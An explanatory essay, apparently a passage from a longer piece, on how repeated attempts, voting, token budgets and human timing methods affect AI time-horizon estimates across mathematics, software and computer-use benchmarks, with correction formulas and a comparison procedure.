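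Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. When maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues in METR's sample, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. For SWE-bench Verified, the larger error seems to be that tests accept solutions they should reject.

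### Agents and people with the same total time

People can also retry a task, and they usually learn something between attempts. METR's RE-Bench compared agents from 2024 with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a program run faster. METR gave both sides the same total time and counted each side's best result. With a 32-hour budget, for example, it took the best of four eight-hour attempts by different people and the best of an agent's many shorter runs.

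With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Counting the best result requires little help from an oracle here, because participants could measure how well their own solutions worked on most tasks.

The agents wrote and tested code much faster than the experts, so they made more progress in two hours. Their advantage shrank over longer periods because a new run repeated much of the previous run's work, while the experts were still improving after several hours. The agents' models are now two years old, so the point at which people overtook them is out of date. The method is still useful because neither side has to work in one long session.

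A newer experiment asked whether an agent that works for a long time does any better than it would by sampling independently and keeping the best result. Pure sampling gives a simple standard for comparison. Suppose one contestant makes a independent attempts at a problem and an equally able rival makes b. Every attempt has the same chance of being the best of them all, so the first contestant wins with probability

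a / (a + b).

The best of four separate attempts, for example, beats a single attempt 80% of the time. On the Elo scale used in chess, each doubling of attempts adds about 120 points on any problem. An agent that learns from its mistakes should gain more than that each time its working time doubles. An agent that gains less would do better to spend the extra time on new attempts.

Researchers applied this standard in 2026 to a problem from a two-week AtCoder contest held in 2022. Contestants had to draw rectangles on a grid of dots to score as many points as possible, and nobody knows the best possible solution. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each in its developer's coding tool, made five runs of 24 hours. Like the contestants, they could submit a program, see its score and improve it.

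Both agents improved quickly in the first few hours and then slowed. By the end of the day, they were gaining less than independent sampling would have given. The best human contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days. Over that longer period, they gained more than independent sampling would have given and finished well ahead of the agents.

The comparison favors the human contestants. The researchers chose them from the top 10 and top 50 of the final standings, so their results were already selected as the best of many attempts. They also had two weeks, while the agents had one day, so the human lead at the end doesn't show how the agents would have done with equal time. The agents' slowdown within their 24 hours doesn't depend on the choice of contestants, but the evidence for it comes from one problem and ten runs.

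When an agent has stopped improving, restarting it can be a better use of the next few hours than continuing. McFadyen and colleagues found that continuing was better for short runs on software tasks, where splitting the budget too early left each agent with too few tokens to finish. When to restart therefore depends on whether the agent is still making progress, which a fixed number of runs doesn't take into account.

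## Do repeated attempts explain the gap between mathematics and agentic time horizons?

Extra attempts raise scores more on exam questions than on most agent tasks, so they could make AI's lead in mathematics over agentic work look larger than it is. One way to measure such a lead is to compare 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. Repeated attempts can explain a gap between two horizons only if many attempts were counted for one and not for the other. The main comparison across domains mostly used averaged single attempts, and it found almost no gap between mathematics and agentic software work.

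### Where the large gap was

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks and compared them with the horizons for its own software and research tasks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on mathematics contests, science questions, competitive programming and METR's own tasks. These horizons were doubling every two to six months.

On OSWorld and WebArena, where agents operate a desktop or a website, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. For a 100-minute software horizon, the equivalent in computer use would be 1 to 2.5 minutes. Horizons in computer use were growing at a similar rate to those in software and were about two years behind.

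METR's software tasks are also agentic, because the model uses tools over many steps, but its time horizon on them was about as long as on the contests. The large gap was therefore between computer use and the other kinds of work.

METR still gave the same factor of 40 to 100 in January 2026, although the estimate came from early 2025 models. By late 2025, GPT-5 succeeded on 62.6% of OSWorld tasks in an average run, so its time horizon was probably longer than a typical task there.

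A fifty-fold gap in time horizons can also overstate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. A model therefore has to improve much less to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The data cover only METR's tasks, so computer-use tasks may not follow the same pattern.

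### How long does an AIME question take?

METR's comparison combined published AI scores with estimates of how long each benchmark's questions take people, and it involved almost no new experiments. Where METR had scores for single questions or difficulty levels, it fitted the horizon and the slope together. Where it had only an overall percentage, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce that percentage. For example, if every task took people 30 minutes and a model solved 80% of them, its horizon would be about two and a half hours. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gave a result within 25% of the full calculation.

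The estimates of how long humans take are less reliable. For MATH, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, he estimated 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his own practice for job interviews.

The AIME times involve more guesswork. The exam gives contestants 180 minutes for 15 questions. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, with the rest spread between them on a logarithmic scale. Under this assumption, the shortest question takes about 5 minutes and the longest about 24.

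METR then accounted for failed attempts by counting the total time people would spend if they tried a question one after another until somebody solved it. It estimated that a contestant who gets about 10 questions right has a 98% chance of solving the first question and a 10% chance of solving the last. If a failed try takes as long as a successful one, the last question needs ten people on average. This raises its time from 24 minutes to about four hours, which is longer than the whole exam.

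METR chose this level of contestant to roughly match the people it had timed on software. Top AIME scorers would need few extra tries, so using them as the baseline would rate the hardest questions at less than half an hour each. That change alone could make a model's AIME horizon several times shorter.

METR did not adjust for failed human attempts on its own software tasks, because people often failed them for reasons that don't apply to models, such as not really trying. It notes that this may make the software horizons too short compared with those in other domains. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises METR's horizons by 28% to 47%. Treating the two domains alike would therefore raise the software horizons a little relative to those in mathematics.

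### The attempts behind each series

Errors in human times have nothing to do with how often a model tried. For that, the source of the AI scores matters.

| Benchmark | Source of the AI scores | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | METR's own runs | about eight per task, averaged |
| Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI | a success rate for each question, with a standard procedure |
| SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI | a standard procedure |
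| MATH | a Hugging Face leaderboard, without entries that used tools | may differ between entries |
| OSWorld, WebArena | public leaderboards | may differ between entries |

Extra runs don't lengthen a horizon on METR's own tasks, because of the way it fits the curve. In the method that METR (2026) sets out, each task contributes a term

S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)

to a weighted total, and the fit makes that total as large as possible. S is the share of runs that succeeded, and p is the chance of success that the curve predicts. For a single task, the term is largest when p equals S. A task that an agent solves in two of eight runs enters as 0.25, whereas pass@8 would count it as a full success.

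Epoch AI's data for Mock AIME (a practice version of the contest) and GPQA Diamond also give each model's success rate on every question, so a model doesn't get full credit for a question it answered correctly in only one of many attempts. Comparing these two horizons with METR's software horizon is therefore fair with respect to repeated attempts. A product that merges several lines of reasoning could still make extra, uncounted attempts within one run, but it could do so on the software tasks too.

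The evidence from leaderboards is less certain. METR warns that many of them mix different scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and manages its steps. Some entries may have used voting or best-of-n, which would inflate scores for mathematics on MATH and for computer use on OSWorld and WebArena. The latter would hide part of the gap.

If voting distorted any trend, it was most likely the one in a second set of AIME scores, which METR collected from online sources as a check. The horizon grew faster in these overall scores than in Epoch AI's data. METR thinks this is because scores for models from early 2024 were missing. Voting scores for the newer models could have had the same effect, since both OpenAI and xAI had by then published results from voting among 64 attempts. METR doesn't list the number of attempts behind each score, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference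 came from voting. Its main AIME trend, in which the horizon doubles about every three months, uses Epoch AI's data instead.

### OpenAI's ladder of contests

OpenAI used "reasoning time horizon" in a different sense when it announced its Olympiad result in July 2025. Its researcher Alexander Wei said AI had progressed through four tests that take top humans increasingly long per problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for AIME and 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

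The ladder takes its horizon from the hardest contest that a model has done well in. It doesn't fit a curve or use a fixed success rate, and its times are for the best humans. METR estimates that the hardest AIME question takes about four hours, while Wei uses a single figure of 10 minutes per question for the whole test, close to the 12 minutes that the exam allows. Because of these differences, horizons from the two methods can't be plotted on the same chart.

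OpenAI's system solved five of the six Olympiad problems, or 83%, but six problems are too few to establish an 80% time horizon. A system with an even chance on each problem would solve at least five of them about 11% of the time. The problems are also separate, so the long exam sessions don't make the tasks longer. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

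Repeated attempts could have raised the score considerably at this hardest level, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many lines of reasoning its system ran for each proof. This is less of a problem at the easier levels, since models were already doing well on GSM8K and MATH with single answers.

Even so, the ladder is poor evidence that mathematics was ahead of software. GPT-5, released a few weeks later, had a software horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, longer than the ladder's top rung. With a slope of 0.6, that horizon implies a success rate of about 59% on 90-minute software tasks. On the Olympiad problems, for which contestants get 90 minutes each, GPT-5 earned 38% of the points, even with each answer chosen by a tournament among 32 proofs. Olympiad contestants are exceptionally good at such problems, so 90 minutes of their time probably represents harder work than 90 minutes of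 a typical professional's. The comparison still shows no lead for mathematics among the models that people could use.

### Horizons in 2026

Software horizons are now far longer. METR's latest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by these figures, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. In May, METR had warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its older tasks. The new tasks extend the range, but their human completion times are mostly estimates.

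*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) provides the closest match for mathematics. It applies METR's method to Project Euler, a website of problems that usually take both mathematics and a computer program to solve. The table compares its time horizons with those for coding tasks.

| Tasks | Model | 50% horizon | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Euler | leading models, spring 2026 | about two to three hours near the top of the ranking | the five fastest human solvers |
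| METR's older software tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | mostly timed professionals |
| WeirdML | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 38 hours | predictions by language models |
| METR's newer tasks | leading models, November 2026 | about a working week | mostly estimates |

On these figures, AI has a shorter time horizon in mathematics than on agentic tasks, but at least some of the gap comes from how human times were measured. The mathematics estimate uses the five fastest solvers of each Project Euler problem, out of many people who tried it. An ordinary skilled person would take longer, so using that person's time would give a longer horizon for the same AI results. METR instead used the geometric mean of successful times, which includes slower people.

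The choice of coding tasks matters about as much. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 about three times as long as METR's estimate, and one of 14.5 hours for GPT-5, about six times METR's. When METR excluded its public tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. A twofold or threefold difference between mathematics and software would be hard to distinguish from such effects, whatever the number of attempts.

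The best-known mathematical results of 2026 can't be converted into time horizons. Full marks at the Olympiad show that a system can handle problems with a 90-minute allowance, but the contest has no longer problems. Nobody knows how long a skilled person would need to solve an open problem. AI may well have become far more capable in mathematics than in other work since METR's comparison, but horizon estimates couldn't yet show it. Repeated attempts wouldn't obviously explain such a lead, since OpenAI mostly gave its unreleased model a single prompt for each of about 4,000 open problems.

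### How much could resampling explain?

Repeated attempts explain almost none of the gap between mathematics and software horizons in 2025, because both horizons came from averaged attempts and the gap was small. The gap between mathematics and computer use, about fiftyfold, is too large for voting to explain, even on generous assumptions. At METR's usual slope of 0.6, a horizon fifty times longer means the odds of success on any given task are about 30 times higher, enough to turn a 50% chance into 97%. Voting raised Grok 3's score on AIME 2025 by 16 points, which multiplied its odds of success by about four. Even if all the mathematics scores had come from voting that effective, correcting for it would still have left the computer-use horizon about ten times shorter than the mathematics horizon.

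Gaps of this size also appear when a model gets only one attempt per question. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model this way, requiring it to answer immediately without written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). The model's time horizon was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics and 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle on a grid. Extra samples can't have contributed to this nearly hundredfold difference.

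The researchers' overall estimate for GPT-6 Astra, probably 15 to 40 minutes, is much rougher. The model got at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assumed the model would fail them all. This cut the main estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. The figures for competition mathematics and KenKen are based only on the real questions. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar figure for mathematics, 30 minutes.

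For computer use, METR points to poor perception and possibly poor tools as reasons for the gap. OSWorld reports inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of 550 sampled failures.

Repeated attempts may matter more in training than in testing. Reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that succeed, which is easiest when a program can reset and grade the task. METR notes that any task a program can grade can be used for this training. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that the infrastructure for this is essentially in place for mathematics, whereas feedback on long tasks is expensive and could take several years to collect at scale. If training produced the lead in mathematics this way, the lead would reflect a real difference in ability and would appear in full in single-attempt scores.

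This also fits a wide gap that Faisal reports within agentic work. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons on real-world tasks. He got about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after an adjustment. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. These are rough calculations from different sets of tasks, but if METR averages its runs, resampling would explain little of the gap.

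METR's new tasks include some that no program can grade. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and judged none good enough to use, so even perfect selection among them would not have produced a usable one.

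## How should a time-horizon comparison correct for repeated attempts?

METR averages single attempts, so its software time horizons need no correction for repeated attempts. A horizon calculated from pass@8 or a vote among 64 answers is longer than the same model's single-attempt horizon, and a comparison with METR's figures has to correct for this. The simplest way is to divide the many-attempt horizon by the factor by which the extra attempts lengthen it, which gives the single-attempt horizon.

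The factor depends on how quickly success declines with task length and how often a model that has failed a task would solve it on another try. For 64 attempts, the factor ranges from 1 to about 185 under different assumptions about these two rates.

### The largest possible factor

Suppose a model makes k independent attempts at each task, every task of a given length gives it the same chance p per attempt, and a perfect selector finds a correct attempt whenever there is one. The model then solves half of the tasks when (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k attempts fail, is 0.5, which means

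p = 1 − 2^(−1/k).

For a 50% chance of at least one success, each independent attempt needs an 8.3% chance of success with eight attempts, or 1.1% with 64. The many-attempt horizon is the task length at which a single attempt has that chance of success.

On METR's curve, the log-odds of success are zero at the single-attempt horizon and fall by β each time the task length doubles. So

factor = 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β).

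A chance of 8.3% has log-odds of −2.4. With β at 0.6, the chance falls to that level after task length doubles four times, so eight attempts multiply the horizon by about 16. A chance of 1.1% has log-odds of −4.5, which takes about 7.5 doublings, so 64 attempts multiply the horizon by about 185. A model with a two-hour horizon would appear to have a horizon of about 32 hours with eight attempts and more than nine working weeks with 64.

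If the slope β is twice as steep, half as many doublings of task length produce the same change in the chance of success, so each factor falls to its square root. The 16 becomes 4 and the 185 becomes about 14.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's data. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need. Its 50% horizon h is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

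p = 2^(−t/h).

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, and the days are independent, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggested that long tasks might follow this pattern because they consist of many steps, and failing any one step fails the whole task.

Setting p to 1 − 2^(−1/k) gives a factor of −log2(1 − 2^(−1/k)), which is about 3.6 for eight attempts and 6.5 for 64. The factor grows slowly because the success rate falls so fast on tasks longer than the half-life. On a task 16 times as long as the horizon, a single attempt has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success under this model, compared with 1 in 12 on METR's curve.

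Ord no longer holds that the failure rate is constant. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the rate rise or fall as a task goes on, and found that it falls. Ord accepts this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The formula becomes p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), where a κ of 1 gives a constant rate and a κ below 1 gives a falling one. The fitted κ is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

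| Assumption about single attempts | 2 attempts | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve, β = 0.6 | 2.8 | 16 | 185 |
| METR's curve, β = 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 14 |
| Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 23 |
| Constant failure rate | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| The model always or never solves each task | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The choice of curve matters much less for an ordinary horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* fitted a logistic and an exponential curve to the same results, and both gave similar model rankings and horizons of similar size. The curves are close near a 50% success rate because most of the useful data are there. The correction for 64 attempts depends on tasks that a model solves about once in 93 attempts, where the curves diverge and data are scarce.

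In the last row of the table, a second attempt never changes the result, so the factor is 1. Real tasks fall between that case and the independent attempts in the other rows.

### What METR's repeated runs imply

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows why a curve fitted to single runs can't establish whether an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose some hour-long tasks are easy for an agent and others are hard, and each has its own constant failure rate. Their average curve flattens out because the agent keeps succeeding on the easy tasks at lengths where it has already failed the hard ones. The curve would look the same if the agent became more reliable as it worked. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

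The effect of retries depends heavily on which explanation is right. If the curve is flat because tasks differ in difficulty, an agent that retries the long tasks it failed would fail most of them again.

Repeated runs of the same task can help tell these apart. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found 83% of METR's sets of runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. Independent runs would have been unanimous about 60% of the time. So the largest factors in the table are too large for METR's tasks.

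The same data allow a rough estimate of the correction's size. In Zhao's model, each task has a hidden difficulty that all its runs share. Requiring r successes in r runs is then equivalent to making every task r^θ times longer, where θ measures how much the runs differ from one another. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the 50% horizon is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when all four runs must succeed than for a single run, which puts θ at about 0.62.

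The same θ determines what a second attempt adds. Let S(t) be the chance that a single run completes a task of length t. The chance that at least one of two runs succeeds is twice the single chance, minus the chance that both succeed, which the sum would otherwise count twice:

pass@2 = 2S(t) − S(2^θ × t).

With METR's usual slope, this reaches 50% at about 1.5 times the single-attempt horizon. The equivalent calculation for eight attempts gives a factor of about 2.4, which is far below 16 and even below the 3.6 of Ord's original model.

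These factors come from a fitted model, which assumes among other things that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The estimate of θ also varies with the data. Zhao found a median of about 0.52 for the strongest models in METR's newer data, and 0.98 across models on tasks whose human times were only estimates. With those values, the factor for eight attempts would be 2.1 and 3.7, respectively. A range of two to four is therefore a reasonable guess for agents on METR's tasks, if something can reset the environment and pick out the successful run.

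Retrying parts of a task can extend the horizon more than retrying all of it. Suppose tests can confirm that each quarter of a task is correct, and the agent can return to the last confirmed point. Under Ord's constant failure rate, two tries at each quarter multiply the horizon by 2.9, compared with 1.8 for two tries at the whole task. Neither method uses more than twice the work of a single attempt.

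One of Zhao's experiments suggests another benefit of restarting partway. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain had 48. When Zhao set the second half as a new task, starting from the correct halfway value, the error rate fell back to that of a short chain. Restarting this way requires somebody to know that the halfway value is correct, and an agent working on software might not behave like a model doing arithmetic.

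### Factors from published scores

Where a model has both a single-attempt score and a many-attempt score on the same questions, there is no need to assume that attempts are independent. The change in log-odds gives the factor directly:

factor = 2^(change in log-odds / β).

The table applies this to scores from earlier sections. All the factors are illustrative, because nobody has measured the slope for these models and scoring methods.

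| Change in method | Change in score | Factor if β = 0.6 | Factor if β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 on AIME 2024: one sample to a vote of 64 | 74.4% to 83.3% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| o1 on AIME 2024: one sample to re-ranking 1,000 | 74.4% to 93% | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 on FrontierMath: pass@1 to pass@8 | 29% to 43% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Six models on Humanity's Last Exam: one long run to ten short ones | 41.7% to 60.6% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
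| Six models on SWE-Bench Pro: one long run to ten short ones | 67.3% to 70.1% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

A vote over 64 attempts roughly doubled o1's time horizon, although 64 independent attempts with a perfect selector could in theory have multiplied it by 185. Eight attempts multiplied GPT-5's horizon on FrontierMath by 2.0 instead of 16, even with an oracle selecting the answers. The factor of 2.0 is close to the estimate for agents on METR's tasks. So when both kinds of task can be reset and checked, eight attempts may help an agent about as much as they help a model doing mathematics.

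The figures for the last two benchmarks leave out part of the effect of retrying, because McFadyen and colleagues also credited any correct submission within a run. On SWE-Bench Pro, counting any correct submission in one long run, instead of only the first submission, raises the score from about 53% to 67.3%, which stretches the time horizon by a factor of about 2.0. Correcting only for the number of runs would miss most of the stretch.

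The formula is least reliable when a benchmark mixes very short and very long tasks. According to a comment under *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's method, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on METR's tasks and GPT-5 scored 70%, but Opus's horizon was about twice as long. The formula would have made it only 1.3 times as long. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, and most are either so easy or so hard for a given model that a modest improvement doesn't change the result. A small rise in the overall score therefore means a large improvement on the few tasks near the horizon.

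AIME questions vary less in length. If their lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over METR's range of 5 minutes to four hours, the factor for o1's vote rises only from 1.9 to 2.0, and the factor for the re-ranked samples rises from 5.8 to about 7.

The slope also needs checking for each benchmark. METR tested a β of 0.6 on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper. Under that assumption, the high scores of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, converted to much longer horizons than the full data supported. Even within one benchmark, the relationship between task length and difficulty may not be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found almost no increase in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a small gain from voting could move a model's horizon across most of that range.

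How much the correction matters depends on the size of the gap. Suppose a model has an eight-hour horizon on a mathematics benchmark based on pass@8, and a two-hour horizon on software based on single attempts. Dividing the mathematics horizon by the largest factor, 16, would reduce it to 30 minutes and put software ahead. Dividing by 2, as GPT-5's FrontierMath scores suggest, would reduce it to four hours and leave mathematics ahead. The largest factor is therefore useful for showing that resampling could explain a gap, but it is a poor estimate of how much resampling does explain.

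### The token budget can matter more

Even when an evaluator counts attempts carefully, changing how long each attempt may run can greatly change the measured time horizon. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports 80% time horizons on hacking challenges at different token limits. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

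That sevenfold increase is larger than any factor in the table of published scores. It came from letting each run continue for longer, but some of it may reflect repeated submissions, since the agents could find out whether an answer was right and keep working if it wasn't. AISI estimated the horizons at smaller budgets by not counting successes that took more tokens than the budget allowed. An agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might have used them more efficiently and done somewhat better.

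Progress also looked faster with a larger token budget. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. AISI had earlier estimated from the smaller budget that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months.

Low token limits especially reduce measured time horizons because long tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking challenges, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and found that the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed limit therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20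 hours.

This result may not apply to every kind of work. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain from raising an already large token limit. But a comparison between a mathematics horizon and an agentic one can be misleading if the agents ran out of tokens and the mathematics runs did not.

### Which rule for which purpose?

*Single attempts everywhere* is the best rule for comparing ability in two domains, such as mathematics and software. It gives neither domain an advantage, and it works for tasks that nobody can reset. However, a parallel product can still make dozens of hidden attempts within one request. Comparing ordinary models in both domains, or the same parallel product in both, reduces this problem.

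*Equal attempts* suits contests with a fixed limit on submissions. It is less fair elsewhere, because an attempt can be a few seconds of reasoning or a day of work. The same number of attempts also captures different shares of the possible gain on different benchmarks. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers, reaching 90% of the total gain took three submissions on FrontierMath and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

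Comparing systems at *equal cost* is more useful to somebody choosing one. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* recommends cost per success, a measure proposed by the security company Irregular. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high at very low token limits because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one to use. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens.

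The total cost has to cover more than tokens. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also includes failed attempts, recovery from mistakes and the effort of reviewing the work. Suppose one model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a second costs $2 and succeeds 30% of the time. The cost per success is $20 for the first and about $7 for the second. If a person must also spend $20 worth of time checking each attempt, these figures rise to $60 and about $73, so the first model now costs less per success. Human review often makes many attempts impractical outside mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work.

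If an AI system may try several times and keep its best result, people should have equal total time and be able to do the same, as in METR's RE-Bench. The human times used to calculate a time horizon should also account for failed attempts. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its software horizons, but for OSWorld, where people completed 72.36% of the tasks, it divided the human times by 0.7236, making each about 38% longer.

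*A curve over budget* gives the most information and is the best choice for judging dangerous capabilities or the speed of progress. A single figure from a small budget could lead a government to underestimate what a well-funded attacker can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models over a wide range of matched budgets and stating exactly what feedback and how many submissions the models had. Producing the curve takes considerable resources because each point needs many runs.

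| Purpose | Rule | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a model's ability in two domains | single attempts, averaged over several runs | 50% |
| Compare entrants in a contest | equal attempts, within the contest's limit | the contest's own scoring |
| Choose a system for work that can be checked and repeated | equal cost, including review | 50%, or whatever gives the lowest cost per success |
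| Compare AI with people | equal human time | 50% |
| Judge dangerous capabilities or track progress | a curve over budget | 50% and 80% |
| Let an agent take actions that nobody can undo | single attempts | 80% or stricter |

### Stricter thresholds for irreversible actions

Resampling is of little use to an agent that sends payments, and a 50% time horizon is weak evidence about whether to trust one. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds a substantial gap between pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed) for every model it covers.

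An 80% horizon is a better starting point, though some work needs much more. METR (2026) says that certain tasks, where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot, are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR's formula for the horizon at a success rate p, with the slope stated per doubling, is

horizon at p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(ln 2 / β).

For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 8 hours and a 98% horizon of 27 minutes. Under Ord's constant failure rate, the same model would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 98% horizon of about 70 minutes.

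The 98% figures are too uncertain to rely on. Kwa and colleagues thought their data were too limited to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. Hamilton argues that the logistic curve forces the error rate on very short tasks towards zero, while real systems still make occasional random mistakes. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data can't show which is right.

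Testing reliability directly is safer than extrapolating it. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, an evaluator would need 149 successes in a row on separately chosen tasks of the relevant kind.

### A procedure for comparing two horizons

1. Decide what the comparison is for and pick the rule and success threshold to match. For a question like "Is this model further ahead in mathematics than in software?", that means single attempts and a 50% threshold.
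2. Find out how each score came about: the number of attempts and submissions, who or what chose among them, the feedback the model had, and the token limit. If both scores average single attempts, apply no correction for resampling.
3. If results for separate runs are available, calculate each task's average success rate and fit the horizon again. This removes the effect of extra attempts without any assumption about independence. METR found that a slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each, so a shared slope is a good default within a benchmark. The slopes in mathematics and software may still differ.
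4. If only overall scores are available, use the single-attempt and many-attempt scores on the same questions to estimate the factor. Try more than one slope, and allow for the spread of task lengths if it is wide.
5. If only a many-attempt score exists, report a range. The true single-attempt horizon lies somewhere between the published one and that figure divided by the largest possible factor for the chosen curve. For eight attempts on METR's curve, that is a sixteenfold range, which may be too wide to support any conclusion.
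6. Check that more tokens wouldn't change the answer. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as nearly flat when the score was rising by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. If either score is still climbing faster than that, its horizon is a lower bound for that set-up.
7. Put the human times on the same footing, with similarly skilled people and the same treatment of their failed attempts.
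8. Compare the remaining gap with the uncertainty in the horizons themselves. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, mostly because of which tasks happen to be in the set, and *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in its early data. A gap of 1.5 times between two domains would be too small to interpret. A gap of fifty times would survive any of the corrections estimated here from real scores, though not the theoretical maximum for 64 attempts.
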